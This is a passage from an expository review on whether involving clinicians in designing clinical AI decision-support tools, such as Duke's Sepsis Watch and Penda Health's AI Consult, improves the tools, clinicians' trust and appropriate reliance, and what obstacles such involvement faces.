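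Clinicians are well placed to help with both of these features, although neither is itself a form of involvement. A night nurse knows that oxygen readings arrive late, and a GP knows which patients can't afford a drug. The result may therefore mean that what a team asks clinicians matters more than whether it consults them. Kouri and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and it left about 60% of the variation unexplained.

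Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) used stronger evidence in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*. They collected 66 trials that directly compared two versions of a decision support system, such as the same advice with and without some feature. They sorted these into 14 comparisons, none of which was about involving users. The largest effect came from showing advice automatically instead of waiting for clinicians to ask for it, which raised the use of recommended care by a median of 22 points in three trials.

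| Review | Evidence | Was user involvement tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roshanov and colleagues | 162 trials | Yes, consultation about the recommendations | Odds of success 1.11 times as high (0.49 to 2.48) |
| Van de Velde and colleagues | 66 direct comparisons | No | None |
| Kwan and colleagues | 122 trials | Yes, but only seven trials had it | 0.1 points better (7.3 worse to 7.5 better) |
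| Kouri and colleagues | 55 studies of use | Yes, consultation during planning or launch | Not in the final model |

Meta-regression can make a feature look more effective than it is, because other features used alongside it may explain the benefit. In the meta-regression by Roshanov and colleagues, systems that made clinicians give a reason for overriding advice had about 11 times the odds of success. When researchers directly compared systems with and without a required response, the requirement made little or no difference, though the trials were few and the certainty was low. If a future meta-regression found a large benefit from involving clinicians, that result would also need to be checked by direct comparison.

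### Systems tested by their own developers

In most of the trials that Roshanov and colleagues analysed, the system's developers helped run the trial. The odds of success in these trials were 4.35 times those in the other trials, with systems succeeding in about two-thirds of these trials and about one-third of the others.

One explanation is that developers may overstate good results or leave bad ones unpublished. But developers also know best how the system works and how to fit it into clinical decisions, and they may design trials better able to detect a benefit. If the developers worked at the hospital, some of their advantage could come from daily contact with the users, a kind of involvement that no review recorded.

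The advantage is uncertain. Kwan and colleagues found that systems developed by the study's investigators improved care by 1.5 points less than others, a difference well within chance. Kwan's team measured the size of the improvement, whereas Roshanov and colleagues counted significant results, and Kwan's team included a decade of newer trials. It is still reasonable to treat developers' results for their own systems as provisional, but not to assume they are inflated by a fixed amount.

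Testing the system at another hospital would remove the developers' influence, but it wouldn't settle whether involving clinicians made the system more useful. If nurses at one hospital help design the ward warning and it appears to work there, independent researchers may still find that it has no effect at another. The first result may have been biased, or the tool may have worked because it suited the first hospital's handovers and phones, and the second hospital's nurses never had the chance to adapt it.

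### From silent running to redesign

Clinicians can keep contributing after the model is finished. A careful team first runs the model silently, scoring real patients as they come in without showing the scores to anyone on the ward, and then compares the scores with what happened. Silent running might reveal, for example, that the model produces more alerts than the test data suggested because oxygen readings reach the live system hours late. Nurses can review a sample of the hidden alerts and mark the ones that would have told them something new.

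Next, the team pilots the tool on one ward with the alerts switched on. Staff can now report problems that could not show up while the alerts were off, such as a phone ringing during the medicine round. The team may change the threshold, the wording or the recipient, and repeat the pilot before more wards join.

Silent running also provides a baseline that the team can't get later. Once nurses act on alerts, some patients who would have gone to intensive care no longer do, so a better response makes the model look less accurate. If quick action keeps ten of the 40 correctly flagged patients out of intensive care, those ten alerts will look like false alarms in the records, and the positive predictive value will appear to fall from 30% to 22%. Clinicians who review individual cases can spot this effect, but measuring it requires a comparison with patients whose alerts stay hidden.

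Feedback has to continue after launch because the problems change. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 hospital papers, 13 of them about AI-based systems, and groups them by time since launch. In the first six months, clinicians typically struggled with unclear advice, missing instructions and lost time. Doubts about the accuracy of the incoming data rarely appeared until months seven to twelve, when users understood the system better. Reports of staff working around a system's limits came mainly from systems more than five years old.

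Changes elsewhere in a hospital's software sometimes disrupted a system that had been working well. Yet the review found no mention of user feedback or similar steps more than two years after launch, which may be partly because there were only 17 late studies. The papers also describe different systems at different ages, so they can't show how the views of any one system's users changed over time.

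Interviews with users point to similar needs. Chen, O'Bryan and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and enablers to implementing and using clinical decision support systems*, combined 33 studies of systems for chronic diseases, mostly in primary care. Clinicians disliked systems that interrupted their work or gave advice too simple for patients with several illnesses. They valued training with follow-up, technical support, and a colleague who championed the system. A team could learn about the two problems before launch by asking clinicians, but providing the training and support they valued requires staff and money for as long as the system runs.

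### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Mark Sendak objected that Schwartz's review had overlooked working relationships between data scientists and clinicians. He helped build Sepsis Watch, a tool that depends on those relationships. It is a deep learning model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using it in its emergency department in November 2018.

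The hospital had tried automatic alerts based on a simple warning score, and nurses dismissed most of them. For Sepsis Watch, doctors and nurses worked with the engineers on how to define sepsis, what the screen should show and who should receive the warning. They chose not to interrupt the emergency staff directly. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who already dealt with deteriorating patients elsewhere, watch a list of patients at risk. They check a patient's record and phone the emergency doctor, who decides what to do. The screen also tracks which parts of the sepsis treatment remain.

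After launch, the nurses had to figure out when to call a busy doctor and how to raise a concern about a patient they had not examined. They also told the developers what wasn't working. This work helped make the tool usable, and a hospital that bought only the software would not get it.

Duke introduced Sepsis Watch without a randomized control group of emergency patients, so comparing care before and after launch can't isolate the model's effect. A skilled nurse who phones about worrying patients might speed up treatment even with a much simpler score. American hospitals were also under growing pressure to treat sepsis promptly, because since 2015 they have had to report how well they follow the recommended steps. The effect of clinician involvement is even harder to isolate, because nobody built a comparable tool without involving nurses and doctors.

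### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check their notes during visits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until the tool showed a yellow box prompting a heart check because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. The tool was useful in this case, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

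Penda redesigned its tool after learning from its own staff's behaviour. An early version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. The new version runs in the background and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice that clinicians may open, and red for a serious concern that they must look at. This fits Van de Velde and colleagues' finding that automatic advice works better than advice on demand.

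In July 2025 Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, published a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Besides introducing the tool, Penda tracked how often clinicians ended a visit with a red warning unresolved, gave them feedback, and had colleagues coach those who needed help. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from more than a third to about a fifth over the study. The coaching therefore contributed to the result, and another clinic that installs the software without it may benefit less.

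The reviewers also judged errors from the notes. A tool that comments on notes will prompt clinicians to write fuller ones, and a fuller note looks better even if the patient receives the same care. The largest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better record-keeping would show most. Some of the improvement in treatment is probably real, because a prescription reflects more than how the note is worded, but the study can't show how much.

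A later randomised trial covered nearly 10,000 visits to 16 Penda clinics, according to NPR. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reports that the newer version, AI Consult 2.0, did not significantly change treatment failure within 14 days. Pkhakadze (2026) concludes in *Takeaway* that a capable AI does not necessarily benefit patients and that negative results should be investigated.

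The trial may have been too small to detect a realistic benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. If treatment fails in 4% of patients, a trial with two groups of 5,000 would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 3%, which would mean preventing a quarter of failures. But if the tool prevented 13% of treatment errors, and every failure came from such an error, the rate would fall only to about 3.5%. Detecting that would take roughly 23,000 patients in each group, and more if the analysis allowed for patients sharing a clinician. "No significant change" is therefore a weaker claim than the "no benefit" in Pkhakadze's headline, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

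Both Penda studies compared care with and without the tool. Neither varied how much say clinicians had in its design, and the tool changed between them, so they don't show whether clinician involvement made it more useful. The evidence so far is that a tool shaped by its users can reduce errors in the records.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

A tool built with clinicians may succeed for reasons other than their involvement. Involving clinicians costs money, mostly for their time, and a hospital that can release a nurse for ten design meetings can probably also afford better engineers, staff training and a help desk at night. Involvement also tends to come with enthusiasm, and a ward whose doctors volunteer to help build a tool might have used almost any tool.

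The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A team may consult clinicians heavily because the problem is difficult or because staff rejected its previous tool. In the analysis by Kouri and colleagues, systems whose developers had piloted them and checked the accuracy of the information had somewhat lower use, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. The more likely explanation is chance or the difficulty of the systems that needed a pilot, since piloting itself is unlikely to put people off.

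Failed projects seldom reach a journal. This makes involvement look more useful than it is if teams publish their co-designed successes but not their failures. It also hides one of the main benefits of involvement, which is stopping poor projects early. If an intensive care nurse persuades a team to abandon a model that predicts what everyone already knows, the hospital saves a year of work, but no trial records it. Poor ideas that no clinician questioned are also missing from the literature if they collapsed before launch, so the tools built without clinicians that do reach a trial may be unusually good.

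Finally, reviewers depend on what papers report. Kouri and colleagues asked the original researchers to check the features the review had recorded for each system. Researchers replied for 30 of the 55 publications, and their corrections changed nearly nine of the 52 answers on average, or about one in six. For the other 25, the reviewers counted any feature that remained unclear as absent. If some systems in the "not consulted" group did involve clinicians, the two groups would be more alike and a real effect would look smaller. The null results in the table are therefore poor evidence that involvement has no effect.

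### A study that could separate it

A fair test would vary the involvement and hold everything else as constant as possible. It might go like this:

1. Several hospitals choose 12 clinical problems. For each one, two teams receive the same data, budget and deadline.
2. A random draw decides which team works with clinicians. That team makes its design decisions jointly with them over at least three rounds. The other team interviews clinicians once at the start and spends the remaining money on extra engineers and designers.
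3. An observer records who took part, for how many hours, and which decisions they changed.
4. Both tools run silently on live patients, and an independent group checks that they are safe.
5. A second draw assigns wards to one tool, the other, or usual care. Researchers with no stake in either tool measure all the steps from use to patients' health.
6. The researchers publish every result, including the projects that a team abandoned.

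Giving both teams the same budget matters because otherwise the study would only show that more money buys a better tool. The 12 problems matter because, with a single pair of teams, one might simply have the better programmer. The HACHI project had no such comparison.

The study could detect an effect on use with a manageable sample. Suppose clinicians respond to 34% of alerts from one tool and 44% from the other. If alerts were independent, about 370 per tool would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But nurses on the same ward behave alike. With 50 alerts per ward and a modest within-ward correlation of 0.05, the study needs about 3.5 times as many alerts, or about 26 wards per tool. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9.5% would take about 55,000 patients per tool, even before adjusting for similarity within wards. Most of these studies should therefore measure use, correct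 decisions and changes in care, and pool their results before drawing conclusions about survival.

Such a trial would still be expensive, and keeping the teams apart would be difficult. A data scientist on the team without clinicians may discuss the work with a nurse over lunch, or may be a doctor. Van de Velde and colleagues point out that some factors are poorly suited to trials and may be better studied through interviews and research on how a system is introduced. Those methods can trace a change to a nurse's suggestion, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

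A hospital group that already has a tool could run a cheaper trial. It would leave the tool unchanged in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and let clinicians in the others revise the alerts with the developers every month for a year. Both halves would start with the same model and receive the same training and technical support. This would test only involvement after launch, but according to Newton and colleagues, that is when teams seem most likely to stop consulting clinicians.

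## Whether involvement improves clinicians' trust

Hospitals also involve clinicians in the hope that staff will trust a tool their colleagues helped to build. Involvement could increase trust without improving the tool, and the extra trust might then harm patients because staff would act on more of the tool's mistaken warnings. Patients benefit only if clinicians follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

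### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a tool, trustworthiness is whether the tool deserves that trust, and reliance is acting on its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, so one can occur without the other. For example, a nurse with little faith in a ward's warning system may still check every patient it flags because the hospital requires it.

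Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Evidence that a tool is trustworthy comes from its accuracy and calibration on patients like those it will serve. Researchers can measure reliance by comparing decisions before and after the advice, as the ward team did when it tested its screens.

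Questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Studies also use the word "trust" for different things. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of clinicians. One treated radiologists' confidence scores as a marker of trust, and another compared how far 295 doctors intended to use AI with and without explanations. Intention may not reflect trust, since a doctor might intend to use a tool simply because the department has paid for it.

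Measures of behaviour can mislead too. Clinicians' rate of agreement with an AI, for example, also rises when they follow bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Eighteen measured what clinicians did, and eight of those recorded how often they agreed with the AI. Only five of the 45 measured attitudes, actions and performance together. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) developed measures that go beyond agreement and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions.

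### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates, which count only the cases where either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

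Suppose a clinician judges 100 cases alone and then sees the tool's answer to each. Both are right in 65 cases, only the tool is right in 20, only the clinician is right in 10, and both are wrong in 5. The clinician alone therefore gets 75 right and the tool gets 85. The clinician switches to the tool's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the tool is right, so relative AI reliance is 60%. The clinician keeps the original answer in 7 of the 10 cases where only the clinician is right, so relative self-reliance is 70%. After seeing the tool's answers, the clinician gets 65 + 12 + 7 = 84 cases right.

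The table compares this clinician with one who trusts the tool more in every case and with another who has become better at telling good advice from bad.

| | Starting point | More trust | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches after right advice, of 20 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Holds firm against wrong advice, of 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 84 | 85 | 88 |
| Misled by wrong advice | 3 | 6 | 3 |
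| Final answers that match the tool's | 85 | 92 | 89 |

With more trust, clinicians correct four more mistakes but make three new ones in cases they would have got right. This net gain of one case may not be worthwhile if the new mistakes are missed sepsis and the corrected ones are needless blood tests. A hospital that measured only agreement with the tool would see it rise from 85 to 92 and might conclude that staff were using the tool much better.

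Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only when the person and the tool together do better than either alone. To beat the tool, the clinician must correct more wrong advice than they reject right advice. At the starting point, the clinician corrects the tool in seven cases and wrongly overrides it in eight, so the pair scores 84, while the tool alone would score 85. More trust only brings the pair level with the tool, so only better judgement meets the definition. The definition is demanding, because advice that lifts a clinician from 75 to 84 is obviously useful, but it shows that always following the tool would have worked slightly better.

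Neither rate covers the five cases where both are wrong and the tool confirms the clinician's mistake. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls this "false confirmation", an error that seems extremely hard to detect. Ethicists disagree about when to ask for a second human opinion. Kempt and Nagel would accept AI as the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the doctor's view, whereas Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. In the example, the first rule would send at most 30 cases to a colleague, and none of the five where both are wrong. The second would send all 100. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish three ways to handle disagreement: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another person. Always deferring would give 85 right decisions here and always overruling would give 75, so asking a colleague is worthwhile only if the colleague can often tell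 who is right.

Measuring the two rates also requires people to commit to an answer before they see any advice, which may make them more reluctant to change it. A nurse who receives a ward alert has usually not yet made a judgement about that patient. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure these things, found three main approaches and little research on whether they are valid across fields.

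### What explanations change

Projects that involve clinicians often choose a way for the AI to explain its output, and researchers have tested such explanations in many controlled experiments. Schemmer and colleagues ran one with 199 online workers, not clinicians. Each worker judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. About half of the workers also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

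Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% without explanations to 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance (71.9% without explanations, 69.5% with them) and trust scores hardly changed. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept both its right and its wrong advice (second column of the table). The explanations therefore improved some decisions without raising trust, and a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

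Other experiments suggest that explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain did not come from people catching more of the AI's mistakes.

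Studies of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust have had mixed results. In the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, five of the ten studies found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease it, depending on how complex and coherent they were. All ten had a moderate or higher risk of bias. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of attitudes such as trust, of which four showed an increase, three a decrease and three no change. They state in their summary that explainable AI increased clinicians' trust, which overstates these results.

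Of the 13 studies in Jackson's review that tested performance, explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when its wrong advice came with an explanation, which was a welcome effect. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

Much of the benefit may come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. A study's design can also hide risks, such as people following wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth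 strep throat screening* reports as a limitation that participants saw only correct advice, so any extra agreement with the AI counted as an improvement.

### When the explanation shows the fault

Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a randomised trial of biased AI predictions, run by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

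Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not undo the harm, even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

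For an explanation to help, a clinician has to look at it, understand it and be willing to act on it. Coloured patches over bone may mean little to a busy doctor who has never heard that models can pick up such clues. A design team member who had seen the model make this mistake would probably have recognised it. This is the best argument that involvement could improve reliance, but Jabbour's trial did not test it.

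### Doctors trained to question AI

General training in AI might be an easier way to give clinicians the same knowledge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or conventional sources. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with serious errors inserted for three of the six cases.

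*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, compares doctors offered sound ChatGPT advice with doctors offered advice that contained errors in three of six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the group offered sound advice and 73.3% in the group offered flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points.

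Automation bias does not explain all of that gap. The control group had good advice on the three cases where the other group had bad advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT, so some doctors may have missed a diagnosis that they would also have missed alone. Jabbour's trial measured a baseline without AI, so the fall in accuracy it found is clearer evidence of harm. Qazi's trial also had no untrained doctors, so it shows that the course did not prevent automation bias, but not whether the course reduced it.

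In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

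Qazi and colleagues call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gives a second opinion on each case, and the trial did not test its effect separately from that of the general accuracy figure. Three other models can probably spot an error planted by a researcher, but they may be less useful for catching mistakes that language models tend to share.

### Ignoring good advice

These trials tested for over-reliance, but clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) ran controlled simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. They distinguish misuse, in which automation bias leads clinicians to rely on AI too much, from disuse, in which clinicians cling to their own first answer. Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that disuse was the more common and more consequential failure, and that appropriate reliance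 was well below chance.

If that is typical, more trust would often help patients. However, clinicians who answer before seeing a second opinion may feel committed to their answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this effect lowered reliance on AI in their experiment. On a real ward, disuse may be less common or take another form, such as clinicians never opening the alert.

The effect of extra trust also depends on who gains it. In Jackson's review, four of the five studies on this point found that experts trusted AI less or considered it less helpful than non-experts did, and in two studies experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. A design workshop that made everyone equally enthusiastic about the ward warning might help a consultant who dismisses correct alerts, but it could harm a newly qualified doctor who accepts every alert and might do better trusting the warning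 less.

### What participation itself does

None of these experiments, which all varied what clinicians saw, tested the effect of having helped to build it. Evidence about participation comes mainly from the projects themselves. Rambach and colleagues note that some of the studies in their review report that participation fostered trust, but a team that has worked closely with clinicians is not a neutral judge of that relationship.

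Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case that involvement builds trust. In *Trust in Clinical AI*, they argue that trust begins to form long before clinicians see the tool, and that involvement helps because developers who understand clinical work can build a tool that fits it. Clinicians, in turn, learn what the tool is for and where its limits are, and can adjust their expectations before using it. The two groups also get to know each other. Sendak's team, which developed Sepsis Watch, met monthly with emergency department leaders. They also trained nurses during the first two weeks of the pilot, presented feedback after a month, and then changed several parts of the workflow. The team concluded that trust in a technology "is rooted in relationships".

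Browne and colleagues also cite interviews with pathologists, who wanted to know what data a tool had been trained on. Some would not trust the tool unless it had learned from the judgements of respected clinicians. Participation could answer these questions directly, because a pathologist who helped to label the images knows whose judgements the labels reflect. But the examples have no comparison groups, and three of the five contributors worked for Philips, which makes medical equipment.

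The share of participants in the Geneva workshops with low trust in clinical AI fell from 20.7% (six of 29 people) at the start to 9.1% (two of 22) at the end. Bjelogrlic and colleagues did not match the two sets of answers, and seven fewer people answered the second time. If four of those missing had low trust, the share could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Bjelogrlic and colleagues interpret the change as a move towards more conditional trust, since later answers referred more to audits and human oversight. The participants were also discussing AI in general, and most were not clinicians.

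None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison, and Newton's review of hospital systems found none either. Jackson and colleagues do not list participation in development among the factors researchers have tested, although they excluded qualitative research on design. Without a comparison, volunteers' existing enthusiasm can look like an effect of participation, especially since Jackson's review found that clinicians' prior attitudes generally predicted whether they accepted an AI's advice.

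Even if involvement improves participants' trust, the effect might not reach the rest of the staff. If six of a hospital's 200 nurses help to design the ward warning, the other 194 know only what they have heard about it. They may trust it because a respected colleague recommends it, but they haven't learned when it fails.

A hospital could test fairly cheaply how involvement affects the clinicians who take part. It could ask for 70 volunteers and randomly choose 35 to join the design sessions. Afterwards, all 70 would judge the same old cases before and after seeing the finished tool's advice, which would be wrong in eight of them. If each clinician's first answer was right in six of those eight, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in relative self-reliance from 55% to 70%. That estimate allows for modest similarity among each person's decisions. The other 35 volunteers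 would be using a tool that others had designed, as most staff do.

### Earning trust or winning acceptance

If participation does raise trust, that is not obviously a good thing. Supporters see the trust as earned. A night nurse who persuaded the team to drop the oxygen flow rate from the model has seen the developers respond to evidence, and so has a sound reason to expect better alerts. The nurse also knows about the faults that remain.

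A more cynical view is that organisations use participation to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. Reviews by Delgado's and Rambach's teams both found that developers mostly kept control of the main decisions. A hospital that asks nurses only about the colour of an alert can still announce that nurses helped design it. Their colleagues may then trust the model more, even though nobody on the ward influenced its accuracy.

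The literature on trust gives some support to cynics about clinician involvement. Schemmer and colleagues observe that earlier research mostly tried to get people to accept as much AI advice as possible. Browne and colleagues say that designers should match trust to a tool's abilities. But they also value clinical champions for raising the expectations of the people whose support a project needs, and a champion can raise expectations for a poor tool as well as a good one.

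An experiment could test whether participation earns clinicians' trust or merely persuades them. Two design groups would work equally hard, but one would end up with a much less accurate tool. If participation earns trust, that group should trust its tool less and overrule it more often. If both groups trust their tools equally, participation is working as persuasion. Without such an experiment, a hospital can at least publish what clinicians asked for, what the team changed, and what it refused to change and why. Staff have better grounds for trust if clinicians could have stopped the project, especially if they have stopped others.

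### Whether anyone can trust software

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting software. People rely on an alarm clock and are annoyed when it fails, but they don't feel betrayed, because the clock has no goodwill towards them and no responsibility for waking them. On this view, trust is for those who can take on an obligation and be blamed for breaking it, so software can be reliable but not trustworthy. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) takes this position as part of a wider argument that machine learning is likely to damage the trust between clinicians and patients.

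Others define trust less strictly. Schemmer and colleagues adopt a definition from research on automation in which trust is only an attitude, the expectation that something will help in an uncertain situation where the user could be harmed. Another approach holds that people trust a tool to the extent that they rely on it without monitoring it. By that standard, a nurse who stops looking in on patients the software hasn't flagged trusts the software.

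The disagreement is partly about words, but Hatherley's view matters in practice. If only people can be trusted, then much of the trust in a tool that a questionnaire measures is really trust in the people who chose the data, set the threshold and promised to keep monitoring it. Clinicians often talk this way. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), an interview study with 22 participants, they described trust in terms of relationships and institutions and treated accuracy as a separate, clinical question. Seventeen of them worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake is usually detectable, for instance from the uncertainty in their voice.

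Clinicians who take part in building a model can judge its developers directly. A nurse who spends six months with the ward team learns whether its data scientists admit mistakes and keep their promises. If they do, the nurse has good reason to believe them when they say that the model has passed its tests. But to recognise a wrong alert, the nurse also needs to know which patients the model tends to get wrong. The team can teach this to everyone on the ward, including those who never came to a meeting, by reviewing missed cases and false alarms with them each month.

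## What stands in the way of involvement

Monthly reviews of missed cases and false alarms work only if someone prepares them and nurses are free to attend. In the 37 projects that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, the common barriers were lack of time, poor continuity and uncertainty about AI. Differences in rank and half-hearted consultation can also limit what clinicians contribute. Many clinicians have no part in development because their hospital buys a finished tool.

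### Time and continuity

Taking part can require little of a clinician's time. HACHI's head-injury project needed its clinician for four rounds of one to two hours, or eight hours at most. The 25 staff who rated Digitale's rules about children on ventilators spent about eight hours in total. HACHI's clinician could argue with the team, while Digitale's team heard from more people but had little chance to notice if any of them had misread a question.

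Finding those hours is harder than the total suggests. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week is on duty for 36 of the week's 168 hours, or 21%. If the shifts fall evenly around the clock and the design team meets ten times at a fixed hour, the nurse will be on duty for about two of the meetings and will have patients to look after during both. Attending the other eight means coming in on a day off or getting up between night shifts. Teams may therefore come to rely on clinicians who control their own diaries, such as senior doctors with research time. Schwartz argued in a letter that these people can't replace practising users.

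Paying clinicians for their time solves part of the problem. Ten two-hour meetings take 20 hours, less than two 12-hour shifts, and paying for them costs little compared with a data scientist's annual salary. But the hospital also needs someone to cover the ward, and a ward already short of nurses can't easily release one, whatever the budget.

Teams can also ask clinicians for less time, as Digitale's team did with its 20-minute survey. The ward team, for example, could show nurses two versions of a screen at the end of a handover. Short formats suit questions the team already knows how to ask. In 20 minutes a nurse can rate a rule, but would struggle to persuade the team that it is predicting the wrong outcome. With coding agents, clinicians do not have to program, but they still have to check the result.

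Clinicians can also change jobs before a project ends. Junior doctors often change departments every few months, and a new member who doesn't know why the team dropped the oxygen flow rate may ask for it back. They could quickly find the reason in the ward team's table. Turnover also has an advantage, because newcomers have less reason to defend earlier decisions. A team could recruit two clinicians for each role and replace them at different times, so that one always remembers the earlier discussions.

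### Finding a common language

Clinicians may be uncertain about AI because they do not know what developers' terms mean. Data scientists use validation data to compare versions of a model, whereas doctors call a tool validated when researchers have shown that it works on patients. A doctor who is told that a model had "an AUC of 0.9 on the validation set" may therefore believe that it has passed a much harder test than it has.

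Clinicians' words can confuse developers just as easily. "Stable" in a patient's notes may describe someone who is ready to go home or someone who is critically ill but not getting worse. A data scientist or language model that takes the word as a good sign will misread the second patient's notes.

A practical remedy is for clinicians and developers to go through one real patient's record together, asking at each step what staff knew and what data the model would have. Some teams also need people who can explain clinical work to developers and technical systems to clinicians. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, the organisation behind the American Nurses Association, recommends in an interview that teams include two kinds of nurse (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). A nurse informaticist, who specialises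 in health information systems, can explain how an alert moves through the electronic record. A triage nurse can explain what happens when the alert arrives while they are assessing a patient.

Goettl adds that getting the right people together is harder than it sounds. One risk is that the informaticist, who understands both the clinical and technical sides, starts answering for the triage nurse. Meetings would then go smoothly, but the team would learn little about what happens in the emergency department.

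### Rank and disagreement

Goettl says some companies building language models employ doctors but no nurses, because people see the doctor as the clinical expert and forget the nurse's role. Nurses who are included may still not be heard. Rambach and colleagues cite a more general criticism of participation, that some groups can dominate it while others remain underrepresented.

The data can reinforce this ranking. Nursing records are often fragmented and poorly standardised, as Rambach and colleagues note, so a team that starts with the tidiest data will probably start with laboratory results and doctors' orders. Nurses' observations then look like a data-cleaning problem. Some hospitals are installing microphones that turn bedside conversation into notes, which could capture care that nobody has recorded before. But Goettl warns that nurses would have to learn to say aloud what they are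 doing, and that in a child's room the software has to distinguish the patient from family.

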